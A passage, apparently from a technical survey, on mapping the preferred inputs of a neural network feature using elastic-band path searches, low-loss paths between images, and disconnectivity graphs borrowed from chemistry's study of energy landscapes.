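When both peaks are known, a chain of points can search for the whole path at once. The ends stay fixed at x₀ = A and x_N+1 = C, and springs connect neighbouring points. In the plain version, an optimizer adjusts the N points between them to minimize

−Σ h(xᵢ) + (k/2) Σ ‖xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ‖²

where k is the stiffness of the springs. Two faults make this version unreliable. *Nudged Elastic Band Method in the CRYSTAL code. Theory and Applications* (2026) explains that, with weak springs, the points slide away from the pass towards the ends, so few remain where the path most needs them. Stiff springs pull the chain straight, which makes it cut corners and miss the pass. On the ring, they would pull the chain inside the circle, where the activation is lower.

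The nudged elastic band corrects both faults by using only part of each force. If τᵢ is the direction of the path at point i, and gᵢ is the gradient of h there, the point moves along

gᵢ − (gᵢ·τᵢ)τᵢ + k(‖xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ‖ − ‖xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁‖)τᵢ

The gradient now moves points only sideways, towards a better path, while the springs only adjust their spacing along the path. For example, with k = 1 and gaps of 0.3 ahead and 0.1 behind, the spring term is 0.2 in the forward direction. Once the band has settled, moving the lowest point along gᵢ − 2(gᵢ·τᵢ)τᵢ, without any spring force, can take it to the pass. This is the dimer formula with the path direction replacing the softest direction. Goswami and colleagues switched between the two methods during one search, which more than halved the number of energy and force calculations on two sets of chemical test problems.

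A band finds a good path near the one it started from, but there may be a better one elsewhere. If it starts as the straight line across the ring, every gradient points along the line, so nothing moves the band sideways and its barrier stays at 1. A little random noise would move it off the line. Trying several different starting paths, such as a cross-fade, a path through a generator's codes and a route through a third peak, somewhat reduces the risk of missing a better path.

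Draxler and colleagues used a version of the nudged elastic band method that evens out the spacing between points at every step instead of using springs, and adds points where the loss between two neighbours is higher than expected. They connected independently trained image networks by paths on which the training loss stayed almost as low as at the ends. These paths ran through the space of network weights, not inputs, but they showed that in a space with many dimensions, a curved path can avoid a barrier found on the straight line between two points.

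### Computing costs and creases

The following costs assume 1,000 steps for each search, which is the length of the climbs by Zhu and Cangelosi.

| Method | What it needs | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight line, 100 samples | two peaks | 100 activations, no gradients | often far too high a barrier |
| line with one bend | two peaks | 1,000 gradients | new dips on the two segments |
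| dimer | one peak | several thousand gradients | may lead to an irrelevant peak |
| band of 20 points | two peaks | 20,000 gradients | may settle on a poor path |

A band of 20 points therefore takes as much computation as 20 climbs. Zhou's team needed 48 seconds to make a MACO picture. If each climb takes that long, a band between two peaks takes 16 minutes. Linking 20 peaks with 19 bands would take about five hours, and running a band for every pair would take about two days. Processing the points of a band in parallel reduces the waiting time. Some searches need far more steps. Draxler and colleagues ran 16,000 for each pair of networks, which took about as long as training a network. Passes can also greatly outnumber peaks. Ballard and colleagues found 1,504 transition states and 162 minima in the smallest network they mapped.

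Creases cause trouble for any method that relies on second derivatives. Within each piece of a penalized ReLU feature, h curves downwards equally in every direction, so there is no softest direction. A pass needs h to curve upwards along the path, so it must lie on a crease. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves that the loss of a ReLU classifier never curves downwards inside a piece, so the loss has no ordinary saddle points there either.

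A dimer whose two copies are on opposite sides of a crease still gives a curvature, but the value depends on the distance between the copies. In the made-up feature from the first section, which has its pass at x = 0, copies 0.1 apart give a curvature of 17, and copies 0.01 apart give 179.

One remedy is to replace each ReLU with a smooth function, softplus, while keeping the weights:

softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

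With β = 10, softplus differs from the ReLU by at most 0.07, and its greatest curvature is 2.5. With β = 100, the figures are 0.007 and 25. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) replaces the ReLU with softplus to calculate second derivatives. A larger β keeps the smoothed network closer to the original but concentrates the curvature in narrower bands around the creases, and the bound on the curvature in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) grows without limit as β increases. A pass found on the smoothed network should be checked on the original.

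Grigsby and colleagues define critical points of piecewise linear functions by the shape of the set of nearby points where the function is higher, which avoids smoothing. Elastic bands are even simpler because they need only gradients. The points on a band may zigzag at a crease, as single climbs do, but smaller steps reduce the zigzagging.

### Low-loss paths between different images

The strongest challenge to mapping features in this way comes from experiments in which barriers between images almost vanish. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) starts with two photographs, A and C, that GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1) assigned to the same class with near certainty. The experiments used the class loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the class, so a loss of 0.001 means a probability of 99.9%.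 The method bends a straight line between A and C, as on the ring.

1. Mix A and C in 1,000 different proportions and find the mixture B with the highest loss.
2. Adjust B for 1,024 steps to lower its loss, moving only at right angles to the line from A to C. Penalties discourage large changes and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.
3. Follow straight lines from A to the adjusted image B′, and from B′ to C.
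4. If the loss on either segment is still above 0.001, treat that segment in the same way.

B′ looked almost identical to B. The largest change to any pixel was 1 to 5% of the largest pixel value in the image. In the examples shown, one round was usually enough for pairs of photographs.

They also tried adversarial images, such as a photograph of a revolver altered slightly until the network classified it as a golf ball. A path from a photograph of a real golf ball to this image needed more bends, but repeated rounds removed the remaining barriers. They compared the straight lines for 5,000 pairs of photographs with those for 5,000 pairs of one photograph and one adversarial image. The gap in the table is the highest loss on the line minus the loss at the end with the higher loss.

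| | Two real images | One real, one adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss, mean | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Highest loss, median | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Gap, mean | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Gap, median | 0.47 | 5.30 |

The median highest losses correspond to probabilities of about 17% and 0.25%. For real pairs, the mean loss at the worse end was more than half of the mean highest loss, so the loss rose only modestly along the line. These figures describe only straight lines. The evidence for the detours comes from selected examples, though Vrabel and colleagues report that they found a low-loss path in every case they tested.

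Another of their examples is closer to feature visualization. They optimized two images from noise for the golf ball class. One looked a little like a golf ball, and the other was a fine pattern with nothing recognizable in it. A path with one bend connected them with practically no loss. Someone comparing the two images would have assumed they were separate preferred inputs.

The same thing happened in an untrained ResNet18 with random weights. Vrabel and colleagues optimized two inputs of 32 by 32 pixels for one of its outputs, and two rounds of bending gave a four-segment path between them with a loss below 0.001 throughout. They could not repeat the test on an untrained GoogLeNet because the optimizer failed to find suitable inputs.

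### Other tests of connected regions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, had already found such paths in CaffeNet, using only the predicted label. If the midpoint of a line had the wrong label, they replaced it with the nearest image that had the right label and repeated this on both halves. They found a path for all 1,000 image pairs in each of three settings, where the second image was a photograph, an adversarial image, or random noise altered to receive the right label.

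The paths can lead to images that have nothing to do with the class. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually changed a photograph of a goose towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step, they removed the part of the change that would alter the network's confidence in "goose", and added a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looked like the terrier, but ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with high confidence. Its confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the final image back to the original goose. They found similar results in networks trained to resist adversarial changes, so such training does not remove these connections.

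In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested whether the regions contain holes. They joined four images with the same label in a loop and tried to stretch a surface across it without changing the label, which would be impossible if the loop surrounded a hole in the region. They filled all 6,000 loops they tried, across six ImageNet classifiers. If this holds generally, any two paths between the same images within a region can be deformed into each other, so there are no separate routes around an obstacle. In tests on regions with a known hole, the method correctly failed to fill the loop when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level per pixel, but it missed holes half that size or smaller.

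### Does high dimension connect everything?

Vrabel and colleagues explain their results with percolation theory, which was first developed to describe porous materials. We can divide the space of inputs into small cubes and assume that each cube independently has a suitable activation with probability p. Two inputs are connected if a chain of suitable neighbouring cubes joins them. On a two-dimensional square grid, one huge connected cluster appears only when p exceeds about 0.59. In higher dimensions, each cube has many more neighbours, and this critical probability shrinks roughly as 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions.

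In their approximation, the share S of suitable cubes that belong to the huge cluster satisfies

S = 1 − exp(−dpS)

For 32-by-32 colour images, d = 3,072. With p = 0.01, only about 5 in 10¹⁴ suitable cubes lie outside the cluster, whereas on a two-dimensional grid with the same p, they would form only small, isolated groups. Vrabel and colleagues therefore conjecture that when d is large, almost any two inputs with similar outputs are connected in a randomly initialized network, and they sketch a proof.

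The weak point is the assumption of independence. The authors note that neighbouring inputs have similar activations, and they expect this to make connections more likely, but it can also create barriers. For example, the feature f(x) = |x₁| has similar activations at neighbouring inputs, yet every path from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = −1 crosses x₁ = 0, where f = 0. Adding 150,000 other coordinates does not create a path around this barrier. A network can compute this feature with two ReLU units, whereas independent cubes would almost never line up to form such a barrier.

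Training also matters. Swaminathan and Akgün compared trained and untrained networks on images with the same number of dimensions. They shifted the untrained networks' scores so that the predictions did not all fall in one class. They filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the untrained ones. The other 643 attempts ran out of refinement steps, which does not prove that a hole exists. The two groups differed in more than training, but dimension alone can't explain the difference in results.

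*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) proves that every class region is connected in certain leaky ReLU networks. The proof requires that no layer is wider than the one before and that the weight matrices have full rank. Leaky ReLUs multiply negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. By the same argument, any two inputs that activate a single unit above some level are connected by a path that stays above that level. Such a unit can't have two separated peaks unless a penalty or a limit on the inputs creates them.

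The proof does not cover ordinary ReLUs, and image networks usually violate its condition on width. For example, the first layer of ResNet-50 turns 150,528 numbers into 802,816. One extra unit can be enough to allow separate regions. A network with one input and two hidden units can compute |x₁|, which exceeds 0.5 in two separate intervals.

*On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets* (Gharesifard, 2026) gives an upper limit on the number of separate regions where the activation exceeds any chosen level. The limit depends on the architecture but not on the weights. It is far too large to help count peaks. For ten units with the logistic activation function, it contains a factor of 2¹⁹⁰, or about 10⁵⁷.

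### When connected inputs can still be separate preferences

If low-loss paths are as common for hidden features as they seem to be for classes, a map in pixel space may show one connected region whatever the feature detects. The map for a feature that detects golf balls would then look the same as the map for one that detects both golf balls and violins. This would defeat the main purpose of measuring barriers in pixel space, but three considerations limit this conclusion.

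Class loss can stay low while the activation falls a long way. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score of the chosen class minus the other score. At m = 30, the loss is about 10⁻¹³, and at m = 7 it is only 0.0009. A path on which m falls from 30 to 7 and rises again would pass Vrabel and colleagues' test despite crossing a barrier of 23 in m. Their results therefore show that good inputs are connected above a threshold, but leave open whether barriers separate the peaks of a score. They also did not test hidden features, and Wang and Ponce's measurements, described in a later section, suggest that some high-level units have separated peaks.

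The detours also depend on which images the space includes. B is already a double exposure, and a generator may be unable to produce the faint pattern that turns it into B′. A smoothness penalty or an average over small shifts could also make the detour much less favourable. A high barrier in a space limited to realistic images may vanish once unrealistic ones are allowed, but it is still useful for describing how the feature responds to realistic images.

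Two connected regions can still be separate in practice. Hill and colleagues group images by how long a random walk takes to move between them, so small barriers within a group matter much less than large ones between groups. Their Attraction-Diffusion method, explained in a later section, tests for this separation using a pull towards a known minimum. The width of a path may matter as well as its height. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), networks placed part of the way along a low-loss path between two trained networks drifted back towards the nearer end during further training.

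Even the barrier on a straight line can help detect adversarial images. Vrabel and colleagues did this by combining the loss along such lines with the network's class scores. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, their method detected one advanced attack with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the best of five other methods. On the simplest attack, it reached only 69.8%, compared with 99.6% for the best of the other methods.

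For each pair of peaks, it therefore makes sense to record the lowest activation on the straight line between them, on the best path in pixel space and on the best path in a realistic space. As a control, one can alter an unrelated photograph until it activates the feature as strongly as the second peak does, then measure the barrier between the first peak and this adversarial image in the same way. If that barrier is as low as the one between the two peaks, the low barrier between the peaks is not evidence that they show the same preference.

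## Drawing and reading a disconnectivity graph

Twenty peaks and the best pass between each pair give 210 heights, too many to take in as a list. A disconnectivity graph arranges them as a tree that shows which peaks belong together. Becker and Karplus (1997) introduced it for molecules in *The topology of multidimensional potential energy surfaces*. Their first example was a short peptide with 139 known minima. *Structural relaxation in Morse clusters* notes that an earlier "energy lid" method grouped minima similarly, but its tree had time on the vertical axis instead of energy.

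Becker and Karplus start by choosing an energy E. Two minima belong to the same group, or superbasin, if some path between them never rises above E. When E is low, each minimum is in its own group. As E rises, groups merge until one group contains every minimum. The disconnectivity graph is a tree that records these mergers. Its vertical axis is energy, and each branch ends at the energy of one minimum. Horizontal positions have no meaning, so they can be chosen for clarity.

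The tree for a feature is upside down, with the level falling instead of rising and the branches ending at peaks. Princeton LIPS's *Disconnectivity graphs* points out that the same flip suits probability distributions, whose maxima usually matter more than their minima.

### Building the tree

Let h again be the activation minus any penalty. To draw the graph, we need only the height h of each peak and pass, and the two peaks that each pass connects.

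1. Put all the peaks and passes in one list, from highest to lowest.
2. Go down the list. At each peak, start a new group that contains only that peak.
3. At each pass, check whether its two peaks are already in the same group. If they are, skip the pass.
4. Otherwise, merge the two groups and draw a join at the height of the pass.

Suppose a feature has four peaks, A at 10, B at 9, C at 7 and D at 6.5. The search has found four passes: B–D at 6.2, A–C at 6.0, C–D at 3.0 and A–B at 2.0.

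| Height | Event | Groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | peak A | {A} |
| 9 | peak B | {A}, {B} |
| 7 | peak C | {A}, {B}, {C} |
| 6.5 | peak D | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} |
| 6.2 | pass B–D | {A}, {C}, {B, D} |
| 6.0 | pass A–C | {A, C}, {B, D} |
| 3.0 | pass C–D | {A, B, C, D} |
| 2.0 | pass A–B | no change |

The tree looks like this (not to scale):

```
10.0   A
 9.0   |            B
 7.0   |     C      |
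 6.5   |     |      |     D
 6.2   |     |      +-----+
 6.0   +-----+      |
 3.0   +------------+
       |
```

The pass A–B does not affect the graph, because the route from A to B through C and D doesn't drop as low. The lowest point on that route is at 3.0, so the barrier from A to B is 7 rather than the 8 of the direct route.

The best pass between any two peaks is at the point where their branches meet lower on the graph. For four peaks, three joins show the best passes between all six pairs, just as 19 paths were enough for 20 peaks. Most of the passes that a search finds are therefore redundant. Of the peptide's 502 known barriers, 20 led from a minimum back to itself, and 89 were higher alternatives between two minima that already had a direct connection. The remaining 393 were still more than the 138 joins needed for a tree with 139 ends.

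### Prominence and persistence

The prominence of a peak is its height above the highest pass that leads from it to a higher peak. When two groups merge, the lower of the two groups' highest peaks has a prominence equal to its height above the pass where they merge. D joins B at 6.2, so D's prominence is 6.5 − 6.2 = 0.3. C joins A at 6.0 and has a prominence of 1.0. When the two pairs merge at 3.0, B is lower than A, so B's prominence is 9 − 3 = 6.0. A has no higher peak to join, so by one convention its prominence is its height above the lowest point of the landscape.

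Here the peaks rank in the same order by prominence as by height, but prominence separates B from C and D much more clearly. C and D are more than 70% as high as B, but each is at most 1.0 above a pass to a higher peak, while B is 6.0 above one. Someone looking at four feature visualizations would learn most by comparing A with B, and could treat C and D as variants of their neighbours.

Topology uses the same construction. The set of inputs where h is at least t may consist of several separate pieces, and zero-dimensional persistent homology tracks them as t falls. A piece is born at a peak and dies at the pass where it meets a piece with a higher peak. The height difference between the peak and the pass is the piece's persistence, or prominence. Higher dimensions of persistent homology track loops and cavities. Dimension one covers the holes that Swaminathan and Akgün looked for in class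 regions.

A merge tree shows which pieces join and the exact height of the pass where they first meet. A disconnectivity graph shows the same thing less precisely, because chemists usually check which pieces have joined only at evenly spaced levels. Becker and Karplus describe their graph as a coarse-grained version of a merge tree.

A persistence barcode contains less information than a disconnectivity graph. It has one bar per peak. In the example, B's bar runs from 9 to 3, C's from 7 to 6 and D's from 6.5 to 6.2, while A's runs to the bottom. The barcode would be the same if C had joined B at 6.0 and D had joined A at 6.2. It can therefore show that a feature has two prominent peaks, but not which of them each smaller peak belongs to.

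Removing peaks whose prominence is below a cut-off also simplifies a crowded tree. *Energy landscape analysis based on the Ising model* describes how to choose the cut-off for patterns of brain activity. The researchers generate random data of the same size as the real data, build its tree, and record the length of its longest branch, measured from the tip to the first join. They repeat this many times and set the cut-off at the average of these lengths plus two standard deviations. In their example, this was 0.0902 + 2 × 0.0471 = 0.184. They then remove the shortest branch if it is below the cut-off, remeasure the affected branches, and repeat until every branch is long enough. This reduced the number of minima from five to two.

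Branch lengths need to be measured again after each removal, because removing one branch can lengthen another. In the four-peak example, the branch lengths are 4.0 for A, 2.8 for B, 1.0 for C and 0.3 for D. With a cut-off of 2, removing D first extends B's branch down to 3.0, giving it a length of 6.0. Removing C then gives A's branch a length of 7.0, and only A and B remain. For a feature, the random baseline could come from the same network with shuffled weights. The tutorial calls its cut-off arbitrary and probably too generous, because the procedure tests many branches in turn.

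Statisticians independently developed a similar tree. *Reconstructing the energy landscape of a distribution from Monte Carlo samples* (2009) builds one by clustering random samples at successive levels. The method needs a distance measure between samples but no gradients, so it would also work for a collection of photographs with a rule for which ones count as neighbours.

### Shapes that chemists recognize

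*Archetypal energy landscapes* (Wales, Miller and Walsh, 1998) compared the disconnectivity graphs of three very different clusters. Chemists now name the common graph shapes after real trees.

| Shape | Appearance | Molecular example | Equivalent for a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| palm tree | one stem with short branches growing directly from it | 13 atoms that attract each other | one dominant preferred input with minor variants |
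| willow tree | one stem with long, dangling branches | 60 carbon atoms | one best input, and others with large barriers around them |
| banyan tree | branches that split into groups of branches | 20 water molecules | groups of preferred inputs within larger groups |
| double funnel | two stems, each with its own branches | 38 atoms that attract each other | two separate preferred inputs |

The 13-atom cluster has the clearest **palm tree**. In *Evolution of the Potential Energy Surface with Size for Lennard-Jones Clusters*, Doye, Miller and Wales found 1,467 minima, and all of their branches grow directly from the stem that leads to the lowest one, so the landscape is a single funnel.

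The **willow tree** is the shape of the graph for cages of 60 carbon atoms, whose lowest-energy form is the football-shaped molecule buckminsterfullerene. Its branches are long because the barriers between successive minima are high, as Wales (2004) explains in *The energy landscape as a unifying theme in molecular science*. The cages can still reach buckminsterfullerene if they have enough energy to cross these barriers.

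The **banyan tree** of the water cluster has barriers of two distinct sizes, small within each group of minima and large between groups. Cutting one branch separates a whole group from the rest, whereas cutting a side branch of a palm or willow removes only one minimum. Wales suggests the hierarchy arises because each water molecule has both a position and an orientation. A feature that responds to several objects, each in several poses, might have a similar tree.

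The 38-atom cluster has a **double funnel**. One funnel leads to the lowest-energy structure, a compact piece of a regular crystal, and the other leads to structures based on the icosahedron. In calculations that started from high energies, the first stage of relaxation took about 10⁹ time units, but the two funnels reached equilibrium only after about 10¹⁴, as many clusters had first fallen into the icosahedral funnel and had to escape. The four-peak example is a very small double funnel, with C on A's stem and D on B's.

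The graph's shape can change as a system grows. According to *Theoretical study of finite temperature spectroscopy in van der Waals clusters*, the graph for a calcium atom with 10 or 13 argon atoms is a palm tree, but with 37 argon atoms it looks more like a banyan.

A tree's shape can also change when only the forces change. *Energy Landscape of a Model Protein*, by Miller and Wales, shows this with a chain of 46 beads. In the original model, all the water-repelling beads attract each other, so many different folds have almost the same low energy. The tree they drew from 500 minima and 636 transition states had repeated splits and long branches, and no single funnel. They then removed every attraction between beads that do not touch in the lowest-energy fold. The new tree, drawn from 500 minima and 805 transition states, looked much more like a funnel, and no large barrier separated any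 low-energy minimum from the lowest one. The chain and the search procedure were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the shape of a tree reflects a real property of the system and not just the drawing method.

Smaller branches can be informative too. The lowest-energy cluster of 55 atoms is a complete icosahedron. Just above it in energy are eleven minima in which one atom has left a corner and sits elsewhere on the surface. These minima form four groups in the tree, one for each kind of face the atom can sit on, because the atom moves more easily within a face than to another face. The tree shows the four groups, but a person has to look at the structures to learn what the members of each group have in common. For a feature, a person has to look at the images in each group.

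### Choosing the levels

The spacing of the levels strongly affects how a tree looks. Becker and Karplus drew the peptide's tree three times, with levels 0.5, 1 and 2 kilocalories per mole apart. All three trees show a funnel, but the widest spacing loses some side branches and the narrowest produces so much branching that the overall shape is harder to see. The spacing also affects how minima are grouped. One group of stretched-out shapes contains two minima at a spacing of 1 kilocalorie per mole and eight at 0.5.

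When chemists draw a tree, they round each transition state up to the next level, as *Effects of random pinning on the potential energy landscape of a supercooled liquid* (2019) describes. For a feature, passes are rounded down. If the four-peak example has levels only at 8 and 0, all three joins move to 0 and the tree becomes four branches from a single point, which hides the two pairs. With levels at every even number, the pairs reappear, but the join at 3.0 moves to 2, so B's prominence appears to be 7 instead of 6.

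Coarse levels are useful for drawings with hundreds of branches. Prominences should be calculated from the exact heights, and it makes sense to draw the tree at several level spacings before describing its shape.

### Width, distance and the number of routes

A tree does not show how wide a basin is. A peak reached by half of all searches has the same kind of branch as one reached by one in a million. Becker and Karplus suggest counting the minima below a join as an approximate guide to the size of the region, but warn that this would make a small, rugged region with many minima look too large. For a feature, it is easy to label each branch with the number of searches that ended there, although these counts depend on the starting points and the optimizer.

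The graph also doesn't show how far apart two minima are. In the peptide's tree, the main funnel consists mostly of folded shapes, but it includes the stretched-out shapes too, because only moderate barriers separate them from the folded ones. Some minima within one side branch look very different from each other. Two neighbouring branches in a feature's tree may likewise end in images with nothing visible in common, such as the golf ball and the unrecognizable pattern that Vrabel and colleagues connected.

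The tree also doesn't show how many routes there are between minima. It contains only the best path between each pair, as *Energy landscapes, supergraphs, and "folding funnels" in spin systems* explains. In the cluster of 13 atoms, 535 minima connect directly to the lowest one, through 911 transition states. In the peptide, by contrast, the two main groups of folded shapes join at 4.5 kilocalories per mole, but only through one path, which passes through a minimum that ranks 34th in energy. A molecule would rarely find this path, so the groups are more separate in practice than they look on the tree.

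A disconnectivity graph shows the same join for a single narrow path at a height of 8 and a broad plateau at 8. Becker and Karplus therefore drew a second diagram, with a dot for each minimum and a line for each direct path below a chosen energy. A group of minima with only one line to the rest is easy to see in this diagram. The difference between a narrow path and a plateau matters for features because there are low-loss paths between unrelated images.

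### Missed peaks and passes

Errors in the search can change the tree in ways that are easy to work out for four peaks.

| What the search misses | Resulting tree |
|---|---|
| pass C–D | The two pairs join at 2.0 instead of 3.0, and B's prominence rises to 7.0 |
| passes C–D and A–B | The two pairs never join |
| pass A–C | C joins B and D at 3.0, and A joins them all at 2.0 |
| peak D | D's branch disappears, and the pairs may join at 2.0 |

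Missing the pass A–C distorts the tree most. C moves to the wrong group, its prominence rises from 1.0 to 4.0, and the tree no longer consists of two pairs. Missing D can also distort the tree, even though D has the lowest prominence. The best route from A to B runs through D, and a search that connects only known peaks may not find it.

If the heights of the peaks and of the points along the paths are correct, these errors can only make prominences too large, so every prominence in a tree is an upper limit, like the barriers used to calculate it. A missed pass or a poor path can make a join too low, and missing a higher peak can hide a join that would give a smaller prominence.

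If the height h is wrong by at most ε everywhere, the heights of peaks and passes change by at most ε, so a prominence changes by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.15, D could disappear, but B would still have a prominence of at least 5.7.

Chemists can miss passes too. Miller and Wales note that even a search in every direction from a minimum may not find all of its transition states. For the cluster of 13 atoms, the number of minima had almost stopped growing by the end of the search, but the number of transition states had reached 12,435 and was still rising. A stable list of peaks therefore doesn't show that the list of passes is complete.

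For larger clusters, Doye and colleagues drew only the lowest branches. Their tree for 55 atoms shows a funnel among 900 ordered structures, but it doesn't show whether the funnel extends up to the disordered structures, which are far more numerous. Similarly, a feature's tree that includes only peaks above 80% of the highest one can't show whether a funnel extends down to the lower peaks.

### Trees of the training loss

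Nearly all disconnectivity graphs for neural networks describe the training loss. One exception is the work of Hill and colleagues on images, which a later section covers. Each minimum of the training loss is a different trained network. A response landscape describes one feature in a network with fixed weights, and each peak is a preferred input of that feature.

The shape of the loss landscape doesn't determine the shape of the feature's response landscape. Training f(x) = w|x| on a single example with input 1 and target 1 gives a squared error of (w − 1)², which has one minimum, at w = 1. But the trained feature is |x|, which has two peaks for inputs between −1 and 1. For f(x) = w²x and the same example, the error is (w² − 1)², which has two minima, at w = 1 and w = −1, with a barrier between them. Both minima give f(x) = x, which has a single peak over the same inputs, at x = 1.

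Ballard and colleagues found a single funnel in the loss of a network trained on handwritten digits. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* contains trees for networks with one to six hidden units, trained to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The number of minima rose with the number of hidden units and fell with a stronger penalty, as in Ballard and colleagues' networks. Networks with identical losses share one branch of a tree, which removes most duplicates.

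#### Landscaper

Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *Landscaper*, present a Python package that automates much of this work. It begins with a trained network and finds the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, usually between two and five of them. It then computes the loss on a grid of points along these directions and produces a merge tree and a barcode. It also computes a single number, the saddle–minimum average distance:

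SMAD = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ/R)(wᵢ/N)

Here n is the number of minima, pᵢ is the difference in loss between minimum i and the saddle where its branch first joins another, and R is the range of the loss on the grid. The weight wᵢ is the number of grid points, out of N, that lead down to minimum i. A low value indicates a smooth landscape with shallow basins.

For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, SMAD was 0.130 for a well-trained network, 0.234 for one with too little training and 0.294 for one that had memorized its data. In a language model, SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065 between 20,000 and 40,000 training steps, while the total curvature at the minimum rose tenfold, so SMAD measures something different from steepness. Connections that skip layers lowered the average SMAD of an image network about 40-fold, but this result is weaker than it looks because, without those connections, the standard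 deviation across runs was larger than the average.

SMAD would be a poor way to count a feature's preferred inputs. In the four-peak example, the distances from each peak to its first join are 4.0, 2.8, 1.0 and 0.3. If the activation ranges from 0 to 10 and the basins are equally large, SMAD is about 0.051. This calculation leaves out the join at 3.0, where the two pairs of peaks connect.

For features, the most relevant finding is that some basins in one chemistry network looked separate on a grid with three directions but were part of one connected valley on a grid with five. As with a generator, restricting the paths can create barriers, so a map with few directions tends to show too many separate groups. Adding directions takes much more computation, because a grid with 51 steps per direction has 2,601 points in two dimensions and about 345 million in five. One could apply the package's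 method to a feature by varying pixels instead of weights, but five directions out of 150,528 would miss most of the possible paths around barriers.

#### Shared weights within a group

Niroomand and Wales used a disconnectivity graph to find which inputs a network relies on. They trained very small networks, with one hidden layer, to detect credit card fraud from 29 columns of anonymized data.

1. Find many minima of the training loss, and draw the tree.
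2. Divide the minima into groups separated by high transition states.
3. In each group, compute the standard deviation of each weight across the minima.
4. Call a weight conserved if its standard deviation is below 0.01.

Before comparing weights, one has to remove equivalent copies of each network. Swapping two hidden units, or reversing the signs of all of one unit's weights, leaves the predictions unchanged. A layer of n units therefore has at least n! × 2ⁿ equivalent versions, or 46,080 for six units. Niroomand and Wales kept only one of them.

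In the group that contained the best minimum, three weights were conserved, all from the same input column. Randomly permuting them reduced the best AUC from about 0.95 to 0.76, while permuting three weights chosen at random reduced it only to about 0.9 on average. AUC is the probability that the network scores a fraudulent payment higher than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These results show that the network depended on the three conserved weights, but they come from one group in one small network. Because the data are anonymous, what the column represents is unknown.

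The same comparison could work for the peaks of a feature. One would look for a property that all the images in a group share, such as a curved edge at a certain position, then alter only that property and measure how far the activation falls. As a control, one would alter equally large but randomly chosen parts of the image.

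## Telling one funnel from several

Chemists usually count funnels by looking at the disconnectivity graph, as *Effects of random pinning on the potential energy landscape* notes. This works when the graph is clear, but people may disagree about the number of funnels when it isn't. Several numerical measures can help, and the best-known landscape for testing them is that of a 38-atom cluster.

### The 38-atom cluster

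The energy of the cluster follows the Lennard-Jones formula

E = 4ε Σ [(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

The sum runs over all pairs of atoms, r is the distance between the two atoms in a pair, ε is the strength of their attraction, and σ is the distance at which their energy is zero. In *The double-funnel energy landscape of the 38-atom Lennard-Jones cluster*, Doye, Miller and Wales mapped the low-energy part of this landscape with 6,000 minima and 8,633 transition states.

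| | Octahedral funnel | Icosahedral funnel |
|---|---|---|
| Best structure | truncated octahedron, a piece of a regular crystal | icosahedron with an incomplete outer layer |
| Energy of best structure | −173.928ε | −173.252ε |
| Barrier to the other funnel | 4.22ε | 3.54ε |
| Minima found | 47 | 446 |
| Free-energy barrier to enter from the liquid | 8.08 kT | 0.93 kT |

The octahedron's energy is lower by only 0.68ε, or about 0.4%. The barriers between the funnels are upper limits.

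The last row comes from simulations close to the melting point, where the thermal energy kT is 0.18ε. A free-energy barrier of n kT means the cluster is eⁿ times less likely to be at the top of the barrier than in the liquid-like state. The factor eⁿ is about 2.5 for the entrance to the icosahedral funnel and about 3,200 for the entrance to the octahedral one.

A cooling cluster therefore almost always enters the icosahedral funnel, which does not contain the best structure. Doye and colleagues explain that this funnel is wider, as *Visualising energy landscapes through manifold learning* (2021) also points out, and that its structures resemble the liquid, where atoms tend to form small tetrahedra. In one simulation at kT = 0.19ε, the cluster entered the octahedral funnel once in 15 million steps and left after about 150,000. Below the melting point, simulated clusters stayed in whichever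 funnel they started in. Researchers first found the octahedron through physical insight, not a search.

If a feature has a similar landscape, a hundred searches from noise might all agree and still miss the best input.

### Monotonic sequences

The four-peak example from the previous section is small enough to test each measure on by hand. Its peaks are A at 10, B at 9, C at 7 and D at 6.5, and its passes are B–D at 6.2, A–C at 6.0, C–D at 3.0 and A–B at 2.0. The tree shows two funnels, one containing A and C, the other B and D.

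A monotonic sequence is a chain of directly connected peaks in which each peak is higher than the one before. A peak's monotonic sequence basin contains every peak from which such a chain leads up to that peak. If the landscape is one funnel, nearly all peaks should belong to the highest peak's basin.

In the example, C leads to A, D leads to A through C, and B leads directly to A. All four peaks belong to A's basin, so this measure gives one funnel where the tree shows two. This happens because monotonic sequences ignore the size of the barriers, so B is connected to A by the pass at 2.0, which is too low to affect the tree. If the search had missed this pass, B would have its own basin, and D would belong to both A's basin and B's. A simple remedy is to limit how far the activation may fall on each step. With a limit of 2, the basins are {A, C} and {B, D}, as on the tree.

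Even without such a limit, the measure can show that a landscape is not a single funnel. For the chain of 46 beads, Miller and Wales counted all the monotonic sequences in their sample and found that only 67 of the 500 minima led to the best fold. Some other low-energy folds had basins of similar size or larger. Earlier researchers had found several monotonic sequences with low barriers that led to the best fold, and had concluded that the chain folds efficiently.

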